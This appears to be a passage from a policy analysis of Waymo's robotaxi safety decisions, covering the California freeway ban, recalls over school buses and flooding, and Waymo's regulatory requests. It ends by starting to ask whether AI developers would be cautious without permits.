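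The DMV may still have influenced the decision without giving an order. Three weeks before the seven cars drove through the cones, the DMV had gained the power to bar a company from one type of road. It could also have made an informal request, as it did in 2023 when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Waymo had another reason to be cautious, since its largest expansion so far was awaiting a decision from the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo had sent the commission additional safety information on May 15, and the commission opened a new period for protests on May 18, the day of the Bay Area incidents.

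However, the committee had also restricted freeway driving in April after incidents in Arizona, where the state is far more lenient and Waymo had no comparable application pending. Because the committee acted in much the same way under both state governments, California's regulators are unlikely to explain the spring stops. Waymo may still have feared punishment by NHTSA, whose powers reach every state.

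### The DMV's order

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

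On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless driving on all California freeways, in both commercial service and testing. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active work zones with crews and equipment, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order became public on November 17. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and nothing had been hit, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

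The June update looks more effective if one counts entries into construction zones than if one counts the days on which they happened. Known entries fell from at least 13 in the six months or so between the public launch and May 18 to three in the 14 weeks between the public's return and November 5, or from about two a month to about one. But if several cars can enter the same closure, it may be fairer to count days, and then most of the improvement disappears, with three days in the six months before the repair and one in just over three months after it. These numbers are too small to settle much, Waymo has not published its freeway mileage, and there may have been other entries that neither side has disclosed. Still, Waymo had presented the update as the remedy for this defect, and its cars drove into construction zones again afterward.

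Waymo's overall safety record does not resolve the DMV's objection. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true even if the cars are dangerous to people repairing a freeway. Koopman and Widen had warned about this weakness of overall comparisons. The absence of injuries is reassuring, but with so few entries it could be luck.

The DMV had not been consistently stricter than Waymo. Waymo says it had told state regulators about the problem. The DMV already had the power to keep the cars off freeways in the summer, but it let them return. It overruled Waymo only after the repair had visibly failed, so it was acting on the same evidence that Waymo had.

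What changed in November was who acted first.

| | April 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Six entries in Phoenix, on April 11 and 19 | Seven entries in the Bay Area on May 18 | Three entries on US 101 on November 5, and the traffic break on November 6 |
| Who acted first | Field Safety Committee | Field Safety Committee | DMV, as far as is known |
| Timing | First meeting nine days after the first entry and one day after the next five | Stop one day after the entries | Order six days after the entries |
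| Where driving stopped | Not public | All four freeway markets | California by order, three other markets by Waymo's decision |
| Who decides on the return | Waymo | Waymo | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere |

In May, Waymo's committee took one day to stop freeway driving. In November, six days passed before the DMV's order, and Waymo has not reported any general stop of its own during those six days. It may have taken smaller steps, such as keeping cars away from US 101 at night. But in its public statement, Waymo describes the California restriction as the DMV's and says it had "also" restricted its other markets.

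It is unclear why Waymo would have been slower the second time. Three cars were involved, compared with seven the first time, and its staff may have thought the incidents were unrelated. A second stop would also have meant admitting, less than five months after the restart, that the recall had not solved the problem. By then Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week and was still well short of its target for the end of the year.

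### The stop outside California

Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where it faced no such order. It told ABC News that it had done this "to evaluate our performance", in keeping with its "safety-first principles" (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

The shared software was a good engineering reason for such a stop, but Waymo already had that reason on November 6 and apparently kept driving in those cities until the DMV acted. The order must have made the difference. It is hard to believe that Waymo learned anything new about its cars from the order, since Waymo has the recordings from every one of them and the DMV does not.

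More likely, the order changed what would happen to Waymo if it carried on. If one of its cars had hit a road worker in Phoenix the following week, Waymo would have had to explain to NHTSA, and probably to a jury, why it was still doing in Arizona what California had just called an imminent hazard. Officials in Texas or Florida might also have felt obliged to issue their own orders. Expected punishment therefore explains the timing of this stop better than an independent safety judgment does, although Waymo's managers may have been sincerely concerned about both punishment and safety.

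The stop also disrupted Waymo's service fairly little, and less than closing a city would have. Freeway driving was available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto, and in all five the cars could still make their trips on surface streets, only more slowly.

Waymo's motive makes little difference to the people who work on freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida. An agency with no authority in those states had, in effect, removed driverless cars from their freeways too. But that effect lasts only as long as Waymo is willing to keep its cars off those freeways.

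### Getting back on the freeway

Before Waymo can return in California, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then review Waymo's changes and keep the ban in place if it still finds deficiencies. These terms are broader than the recall, which covered only construction zones and emergency vehicles inside them. The traffic break on Interstate 280 would not have counted as a failure of the recall remedy, but Waymo must now show that its cars can handle traffic breaks.

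The DMV has not published a pass mark, such as a number of test miles or a maximum rate of entries, and it gave no timetable. Its staff will have to decide how much evidence is enough, as Waymo's Safety Board does. Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which puts it back at the stage before the employee rides.

The order matters most for the decision to restart. Waymo was quick to stop in the spring, but it was too optimistic about its repairs. After the April restrictions, it allowed freeway driving, relying on better information about closures, and seven cars drove through the cones in May. After the recall, it allowed freeway driving, relying on new software, and three more cars entered a closure in November. Both times, Waymo's own employees judged the repairs, and the company wanted its cars back on the road. In California, someone outside the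 company now makes that judgment, and may also be too optimistic, or too slow.

So far, the ban may not have kept Waymo off freeways any longer than its own caution would have. After the May stop, the company took 37 days to begin returning to freeways and 71 days to reopen freeway rides to the public. At the same pace, it would begin returning around December 18, 2026, and reopen public rides around January 21, 2027. No return date had been announced by late November.

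Phoenix will probably give the clearest sign of when the ban starts to delay Waymo's return to California freeways. If Waymo puts driverless cars back on the freeways in Phoenix while the DMV still refuses, it will have shown that it thinks the cars are ready, and the DMV will be responsible for any further delay in California. If Waymo stays off freeways everywhere until California agrees, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether it is still fixing the software or is unwilling to contradict the regulator.

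## School buses, flooded roads and federal investigators

The California DMV could order Waymo off the state's freeways because driverless cars in California need its permit. NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, has no such permit to withdraw. It can demand information and, after a long process, force a recall, but Waymo's cars normally keep driving in the meantime. Federal cases are therefore a good way to see how Waymo handles a known fault when nobody has ordered it to stop. Waymo kept its cars on the road during school hours in Austin while they repeatedly passed stopped school buses, but it restricted its whole fleet the same day it lost one empty car to a flood in San Antonio.

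### How voluntary a voluntary recall is

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The order doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without crashing, so the agency has to learn of it some other way, such as from the news, a complaint or the company.

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can open a preliminary evaluation and send the company a list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on December 3, 2025, asked for video of every known school bus incident, the software version involved, and whether Waymo had grounded any cars afterwards and why. A company that does not answer fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. The fines for passing a school bus come from state and local law and are far smaller.

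Under the federal Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. Federal regulations then give it five working days to file a report. The deadline runs from the company's own decision, which leaves room for delay, but NHTSA maintains, and a federal court has agreed, that the duty to notify also arises when the company should have recognised the defect. The agency can also order a recall itself after investigating and hearing the company's side.

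A "voluntary recall" is one that no agency has ordered. The company has some freedom in deciding whether a fault is a safety defect, but once it decides that the fault is one, it must report and remedy it. A Waymo recall need not take any car off the road, because the company owns the whole fleet and can update the software itself.

### Passing stopped school buses

The school bus fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from obstructing buses, the kind of problem San Francisco had complained about. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were flashing or the stop arm was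 out.

Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, paused, then turned across the front of the bus and drove down its other side, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the agency's interest to a media report of this incident. NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been others, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

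| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | NHTSA | Opened an investigation |
| October 29 | Austin school district | Wrote to Waymo after recording 12 illegal passes |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Decided to send out a software fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo | Installed the fix across the fleet |
| November 20 | Austin school district | Counted 19 passes and demanded that Waymo stop driving at bus times |
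| November 24 | NHTSA | Asked whether Waymo had stopped and whether it would file a recall |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board | Decided on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo | Filed the recall, covering 3,067 cars |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymo's cars | Passed two more school buses in Austin |
| January 23 | NTSB | Opened its own investigation |
| November 9 | NHTSA | Announced a review of whether the fix had worked |

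Waymo says it found the fault while analysing a rise in the number of passes, and that its engineers wrote the repair in October. It gives no exact day, so they may have started before or after NHTSA opened its investigation. The district's first letter is less likely to have prompted the repair. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the letter asked for $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action, but it went out only a day before the committee approved software that evidently already existed.

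The recall probably owed more to outsiders. Every car had the fix by November 17, but Waymo had still not announced a recall a week later, when Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it planned one (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The Safety Board decided on a recall eight days after that. It might have done so anyway, because the Field Safety Committee had begun studying the risk on October 30.

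The recall didn't change how the cars drove, since they already had the new software. But it put Waymo on record in a public filing as having remedied a safety defect, and NHTSA is now testing that claim. Most of the incidents the agency knows of happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

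### The request from Austin's schools

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district's lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had done more work on the software and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. They asked for an answer by the end of the same day.

Five of the 19 passes happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one case, a student had just walked in front of the bus and had not yet reached the kerb when the car went by. The installation took until November 17, so some of the five cars may not have received the update yet. If so, the updated software may have been sound, but Waymo gave its assurance too early.

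Waymo refused. District representative Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". Waymo's December 5 statement did not explain the refusal, according to CBT News. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the statement, in which chief safety officer Mauricio Peña said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and that the highest standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

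Waymo's case for continuing to operate can be pieced together from its recall report. None of its cars had hit anyone while passing a school bus. The sensors and software that detect pedestrians were working normally throughout, so a car that wrongly passed a bus should still have braked for a child. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally all the time. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 recorded passes in the Austin district, compared with Waymo's 19.

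But the comparison also depends on how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses. If they encountered very few, 19 passes could be a worse record than the average driver's. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for each car's number of encounters.

Pickford made a different objection, telling the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". In principle, Waymo's cars should learn better than people do, because they share software and one repair corrects every car at once. That was presumably why Waymo preferred repairing the software to parking the cars, but this works only if the repair covers the whole problem.

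The January 12 incident shows why it did not. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's point about human drivers. But the November update had corrected only one way a car could wrongly proceed, and it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer.

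By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Four of these were added over nine weeks, some of them holidays. That is well below the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, so the update probably helped in Austin. NHTSA's finding is harder to reconcile with this, since at least 14 of Austin's 23 incidents came before the update. The agency must have counted many incidents in other places or at later dates.

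Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals, and says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Schools were on summer holiday for part of that period, and a car that illegally passes a school bus is not always cited. Even so, Waymo's cars may have both failed in the winter and performed much better since spring.

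On January 23, the same day the NTSB opened its investigation, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo notified the agency that day and filed the crash report required by the standing order five days later. NHTSA opened another investigation. The collision does not seem to have changed Waymo's mind about Austin. The district repeated its request afterwards, and in March Pickford was still saying that Waymo had refused.

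### Driving into water

On the evening of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and recovering it later that week took most of a day.

According to its report to NHTSA, Waymo began changing its maps and tightening its weather controls on April 20 to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It also closed its San Antonio service. When the Safety Board chose a recall four days later, Waymo had no software to make the cars stop at deep water, so the restrictions served as an interim remedy for all 3,791 cars. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo would have to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

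No authority is known to have asked for any of this. GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* notes that more than a week later, NHTSA had still not said whether it would investigate. Judged on events from April 20 onwards, this is one of the clearest cases of Waymo stopping on its own initiative.

It looks less impressive in light of earlier incidents. Another Waymo car had become stuck in high water in San Antonio about two weeks before. In September 2025, cars carrying passengers had got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, and Waymo paused service there for three days. It then opened in San Antonio in February 2026 with cars that could still drive into a flood. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness had apparently existed for four years. A readiness review for a new city is supposed to catch such a weakness, and the reviewers either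 missed it or thought the risk acceptable.

The interim restrictions failed after a month. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, much of it during the afternoon rush hour. One empty Waymo car had to be recovered, and the company told the local newspaper AJC (2026) that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a Waymo that afternoon. Her car got stuck in water three times, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. She said the car entered one flooded road at normal speed.

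Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company said these alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others evidently did not give enough warning either. Restrictions based on forecasts cannot protect cars from unpredicted flooding, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to a burst water main. The recall also missed part of the problem, because it concerned faster roads and one of the places where Knudsen's car got stuck was a church parking lot.

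After the Atlanta incident, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston by May 21, and San Antonio was also closed, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Nashville soon followed (Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*). By then NHTSA was in touch with the company about Atlanta and had said it was prepared to act (Quartz, 2026), so these later pauses are weaker evidence of independent caution than the April 20 restrictions. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week.

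Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". His comment describes a company limited by its technology. A company willing to take more risk could have kept its cars running in those storms, but some of them would have ended up in floodwater.

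A similar situation arose in San Francisco on November 18. A Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes that were still passable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Stopping was safer than driving into the water. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day.

Five days later Waymo closed the service again, this time before the storm arrived. The company said it was acting "proactively" (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie said Waymo had agreed to pause, which suggests that somebody had asked (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Both accounts could be true. City officials were already telling everyone to avoid unnecessary travel, so Waymo had little business to lose and would have caused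 a lot of anger if its cars had blocked the roads.

### Why Waymo stopped for floods and not for buses

The best explanation for the difference is whether Waymo thought it had a repair. In November 2025 its engineers had found and corrected a specific software error, so Waymo could reasonably expect the passes to end within days. In April 2026 it had no repair to install, so it could only keep the cars away from water. Freeway construction zones fit the same pattern. When the June software proved inadequate, Waymo filed another recall whose remedy, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents behind that recall, three of them on November 9, two days before the DMV's order.

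But by the middle of January Waymo knew that its cars were still passing school buses after the repair, so confidence in the software can hardly explain why it kept operating during the hours when school buses run.

Cost may explain why Waymo paused service for storms and floods but not for the school district. The district wanted the cars parked for more than eight hours of the day, including both rush hours, until Waymo gave a guarantee that no engineer could honestly give. A storm passes in a few days, and few people want to travel in one. The San Antonio closure lasted longer, about three weeks or more, but that service was two months old and had only dozens of cars. Waymo could also have tried a partial pause, such as keeping its cars off streets when buses were due to pick up children there. It had already used its maps this way to avoid floods. It is not publicly known whether Waymo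 offered the district anything similar.

Severity is a weaker explanation. A car in a flooded creek can drown its passengers, and a Waymo car had just gone into one, while the school bus incidents had injured nobody. Yet Waymo's own launch criteria require it to consider the worst plausible result of each known bug, and for a car that drives past a bus while children are crossing, that result is a child's death. Waymo must have been relying on its cars to brake in time. They probably would have in most cases, but the school bus law exists so that children's safety doesn't depend on that.

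In the bus case, Waymo kept driving despite a federal investigation, a school district threatening legal action and a steady supply of video. In the flood case, it stopped before any official was known to have shown an interest. If fear of punishment determined how cautious Waymo was, the company should have been more careful around the buses. The pressure probably helped produce a recall, but it did not get the cars off the road.

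The investigations did not noticeably slow Waymo's growth either. Its December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars, and the two recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The fleet had grown by nearly half while the federal investigations were under way.

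## What Waymo asks of lawmakers and cities

If regulations are holding Waymo back, its requests to the authorities should show where. Waymo made some of its most detailed requests in R.25-08-013, a rulemaking the CPUC opened in August 2025 to revise its rules for carrying passengers in automated cars. The judge in charge sent the companies a list of questions in January 2026, and Waymo (2026) answered on January 30, two days after applying to expand into San Diego and Sacramento.

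Waymo's requests were mostly about who may ride and how much paperwork each change requires. It did not ask for more territory, faster roads or a larger fleet. It had little reason to, because the DMV had already approved nearly everything but snow and ice, and the CPUC had never capped its fleet.

### Fewer limits on its own service

California does not let robotaxis carry unaccompanied minors. Waymo asked the CPUC to first allow rides for 14- to 17-year-olds with their parents' permission, which it already offered in Phoenix, and to leave every other issue for later. It argued that the risks were much like those of ride-hailing and public transport, which minors can use, and that each operator should set its own minimum age.

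The ban on minors is the clearest binding limit in the filing. Waymo has the cars, runs the same service in a state that permits it, and wants to start in California. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated September 4, Commissioner Matthew Baker did the opposite of what Waymo had asked, dealing with most of the other early issues and leaving minors for later. The ban reduces Waymo's ridership but does not affect where its cars drive.

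Waymo did better with its smaller requests. The proposal has no legal force until the commissioners adopt it, which they could do on October 8 at the earliest.

| What Waymo wanted | Its reason | Baker's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff grant exemptions from the general rules for passenger carriers, with no yearly renewal | The facts behind an exemption seldom change | Yes, for the kinds of exemption that companies already have |
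| Staff restore a suspended permit after the DMV has restored its own | Staff already issue most of the permits | Yes, if the company shows that it has resolved the cause |
| No new 30-day period on the road when a company's operational design domain changes | The 30 days are meant for newcomers | Yes |
| No wider publication of companies' domains | The DMV already publishes them | No |
| Airport authorities decide on airport service | Airports pose no special risk to robotaxi passengers | In part, since companies must also cover airport risks in their safety plans |

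A company's opposition to a rule doesn't necessarily mean the rule would slow it down, because every filing costs money and gives officials a chance to ask for more. Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to repeat the 30-day requirement whenever they added a new type of road, such as freeways. Waymo objected, although it had carried employees on freeways for more than a year before it admitted the public and would have met the rule many times over. The rule would not have done much for safety either, because the first known entry into a freeway construction zone came five months after the public launch, and 30 days with a single test car would probably have missed the fault.

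Waymo also opposed any standard for how quickly a passenger must be able to reach a support agent. It argued that staffing and response times change as fleets grow and cars need less help. It offered instead to state its expected response times in its safety plan, but added that it might no longer be able to publish that plan if the CPUC demanded much more detail about its internal operations.

The judge had also asked about the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to come in faster than staff could handle them, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two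 minutes or more. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that waits three minutes at a dark junction still blocks it for three minutes. However, not all of the stops involved traffic lights, and some were ordinary waits in heavy traffic. Waymo told the CPUC that the episode raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking. It had already added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Waymo wanted to judge for itself whether these fixes were adequate, as it had with the freeways and the school buses.

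Waymo at first claimed that the figures for these stops were confidential. It then released them voluntarily, but kept the same claim for its quarterly reports. It also once sued California to keep crash data secret, according to Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025). Such data could help a competitor, so secrecy need not mean that Waymo has something to hide, but secrecy does make Waymo's caution harder for outsiders to check.

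### Stricter rules for Tesla

Waymo was much keener on regulating Level 2 systems, which steer and brake but need a human driver to supervise them constantly. Tesla uses such a system, with a driver at the wheel, for a ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area that it markets as "Robotaxi".

Waymo asked the CPUC to make companies that run Level 2 services tell passengers what the system can do, warn them that the driver must watch it constantly, and get their consent before every trip. CPUC staff would review each company's plan. Waymo also wanted to stop these companies from calling their services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi", and to make them file the same quarterly reports as robotaxi companies.

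Tesla answered that the reports would be burdensome and confuse consumers, and that existing law covers misleading advertising. In its reply comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, it also defended using Level 2 cars to carry passengers, and cited Lyft and San Francisco's airport in support. Waymo had not asked to ban the practice, though, so the dispute was mainly about labels and data.

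Waymo has a good argument for clear labels. Google's commuters stopped watching the road in 2012, and so did Uber's operator in Tempe in 2018. A passenger who believes the car is driving itself has no reason to object when the driver looks at a phone.

Waymo's position on reporting is harder to defend. In the same proceeding, it proposed that companies with at least three years under a driverless deployment permit should report once a year, as ride-hailing companies do, instead of every quarter. Waymo reached three years in August 2026. Cruise won approval on the same day as Waymo in 2023 but has since closed, so Waymo was probably the only company that could benefit. If the CPUC had accepted both ideas, Tesla would have started quarterly reports around the time Waymo stopped them.

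Waymo's fleet is growing so fast that annual figures would often describe a much smaller service than the one on the road. Less information would be lost now than when Waymo made the proposal, because the DMV has since begun to require its own reports on stalled cars.

### San Diego asks for a say

Waymo wants the state, rather than each city, to decide where robotaxis may operate. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, challenged that arrangement before the service opened. Waymo (2025) announced its plans for the city on November 3, 2025, while it was still working to expand its permits. In January 2026, the transit system's board decided to protest to both the CPUC and the DMV. According to the Times of San Diego (2026), the board also wanted to keep driverless cars from serving the airport and urged the state to "restore local control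 and the right of communities to vote" on them.

Jobs were a large part of the objection. "No corporation should be allowed to quietly replace people with machines," said Sean Elo-Rivera, a city councilmember who chairs the transit system's taxi committee. The committee sent the CPUC its own protest, arguing that taxis face more local oversight than app-based services and that driverless cars with no local rules would widen the gap.

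Waymo replied on February 24 that neither protest disputed the completeness of its application or the adequacy of its safety plan. It said the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had already considered a municipal veto when it created its driverless programme, and had rejected the idea because it would produce a patchwork of local rules. CPUC staff agreed in August that the protests were out of scope, and wrote that local control was a matter for rulemaking R.25-08-013.

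That referral has done little for San Diego so far. Baker's proposal covers exemptions, suspended permits, published domains, airports and purpose-built vehicles, and the only early issue it defers is unaccompanied minors. Of the comments it summarises, those from local branches of the SEIU, a service workers' union, came closest to calling for local control. The branches wanted local agencies to approve the return of a suspended permit, but the proposal would leave that decision to CPUC staff. The CPUC could still take up local control at a later stage.

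On September 14, 2026, soon after the service opened, the city council unanimously passed a resolution on driverless cars. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that it urged the state to let cities decide whether and how the cars may operate. According to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026), published before the vote, the resolution also called for worker protections and backed H.R. 10033, a federal bill that would require driverless car companies to coordinate with emergency services.

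The San Diego City Council's resolution placed no limit on Waymo. The council could only ask the state for powers it did not have, and Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, describes the resolution as a first step. Local transport officials repeated the request in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

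Disability groups took different positions. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board, in *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), urged the city to take a regulatory role so that Waymo would not worsen transport inequities for disabled and older people. Two months later, the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind of California wrote to the CPUC in support of the expansion.

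### For and against local control

Other California cities have wanted the same power. In January 2024 State Senator Dave Cortese introduced SB 915, a bill to let local governments regulate automated vehicles. San Francisco passed a resolution supporting the bill, and the Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many drivers, praised the resolution as putting public safety first. The bill died. In September 2025 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommended that the city support state and federal bills that "prioritize local control".

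The free-market R Street Institute argues that SB 915 could have seriously hindered the industry, because California's big urban areas contain so many separate cities (*Robotaxis Make Headway in California*). A ride from Santa Monica to Pasadena has to cross Los Angeles, so a ban there would make the ride impossible even if the other two cities welcomed driverless cars. A veto would also let a city refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting its taxi trade.

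Cities can answer that stalled cars block their buses and fire engines, and that their voters include the drivers who may lose work. Neither the CPUC nor the DMV has to consider how a service will affect taxi drivers. Cities could also have some control without having a veto. San Francisco had asked the state only for growth in stages, and the state could give a city power over only a few streets or hours.

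Waymo already accepts a local veto at airports. It told the CPUC that airport authorities are best placed to decide how robotaxis use their property, and it had permission at five California airports in January 2026. Separate rules make more sense for an airport than for a city, because the airport authority controls the site and a car can usually drive around it. Still, Waymo has shown that it can negotiate with local bodies one at a time, so its case against citywide bans is stronger than its case against local conditions on particular places.

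### Washington, New York and Boston

In March 2025 Waymo said it would open in Washington, DC, in 2026, "pending approval" (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Plans DC Robotaxi Service Debut as US Plans New Standards*, 2025). A year later the law in Washington and New York still required a human operator behind the wheel (Axios, *Why Waymo could face roadblocks*, 2026). Lawmakers would have to change the law first, so Waymo could not solve this by applying for a permit. It could have run a service with employees in the driver's seat, as it did in Phoenix from 2018, but then it would have had to pay a driver for every car.

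By March 2026, city leaders in Boston and Seattle were proposing ordinances to prohibit driverless cars. Axios warned that Waymo could lose its lead over competitors if it misread local politics.

Washington is good evidence that a law kept Waymo out of a city it wanted to enter. When Waymo announced its plans for Washington, it also planned to open in Atlanta and Miami later in 2025. Its cars were driving in Atlanta by that September and on Miami's freeways by the following spring, while the law in Washington still required a driver. The comparison is imperfect because the Washington opening was planned for 2026, and most of that year was still left. Waymo had also chosen that date before the law allowed the service, perhaps partly to put pressure on lawmakers. Bloomberg Law noted that a service in the capital would expose members of Congress to self-driving cars while they considered federal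 standards.

Being shut out of three cities does not necessarily slow Waymo's overall growth. About half the country permits driverless cars, according to Axios, so Waymo can use cars in Denver or Tampa that it cannot use in Washington. As long as Waymo has fewer cars than the cities that allow them could use, a ban mostly changes where the cars go. Bans will matter more as the fleet grows, especially in New York, the country's largest city.

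Waymo's technology might limit its service in New York and Boston even if the law changed. Both cities have snowy winters, and California's approval, though broad, does not cover widespread snow. Waymo's service in Denver, which opened in September, should show how well its cars handle snow.

### Two ways to read the requests

The requests fit a company that wants to grow faster than the authorities allow. Waymo asked first for permission to carry teenagers, sought lighter reporting requirements for itself, opposed giving cities a veto, and announced plans to serve cities before it had permission. On this reading, its rollout would speed up if the authorities lifted their restrictions.

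But a company can be strict with itself and still dislike permits. If Waymo's Safety Board has already reviewed a new area, a second review by the CPUC may seem to the company like a delay with no benefit. Waymo also left its freeway permission unused for years, so it does not use every permission as soon as it gets it. Apart from the request about teenage riders, most of what it wanted from the CPUC would have reduced paperwork without opening new streets to its cars. This reading fits the California filing better, while the first reading better fits what Waymo did in Washington.

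Waymo's support for regulation is open to the same doubt. It has a genuine reason to want careful rivals, because one company's crash can turn the public and officials against all of them, as Uber's and Cruise's did. Its warnings about Level 2 also concern a danger that led Google to give up a product. But Waymo does not run a Level 2 service, so strict rules for such services do not burden it. California's demand for a safety case was likewise easy for Waymo to meet, because it already had one.

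But Waymo also took some positions that favoured its rivals. It opposed requiring companies in the pilot programmes to publish their operating domains, although it already had to do so for its own paid driverless service. It also supported letting driverless pilot services carry passengers to airports, which would help newcomers such as Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

A better test of Waymo's sincerity is whether it will accept a rule it might fail. In its January filing, it agreed to tell the CPUC its expected response times and its procedures for shared rides, and to follow the rules for minors that already apply to ride-hailing companies, except those about drivers. But it opposed the only numerical standard the judge asked about, a maximum time to reach a support agent.

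## Whether AI developers hold back without outside approval

In Arizona, no authority had to approve Waymo's cars before they drove with nobody inside, and the company still took years to offer such rides widely. The developers of the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not need a permit in the United States to release a model. Waymo's history might seem to show that they can be trusted to wait until a model is safe. Spelled out, the argument is:

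1. Waymo was careful.
2. Its care came from within the company, not from the authorities.
3. AI developers have motives much like Waymo's.
4. AI developers will therefore be careful without permits.

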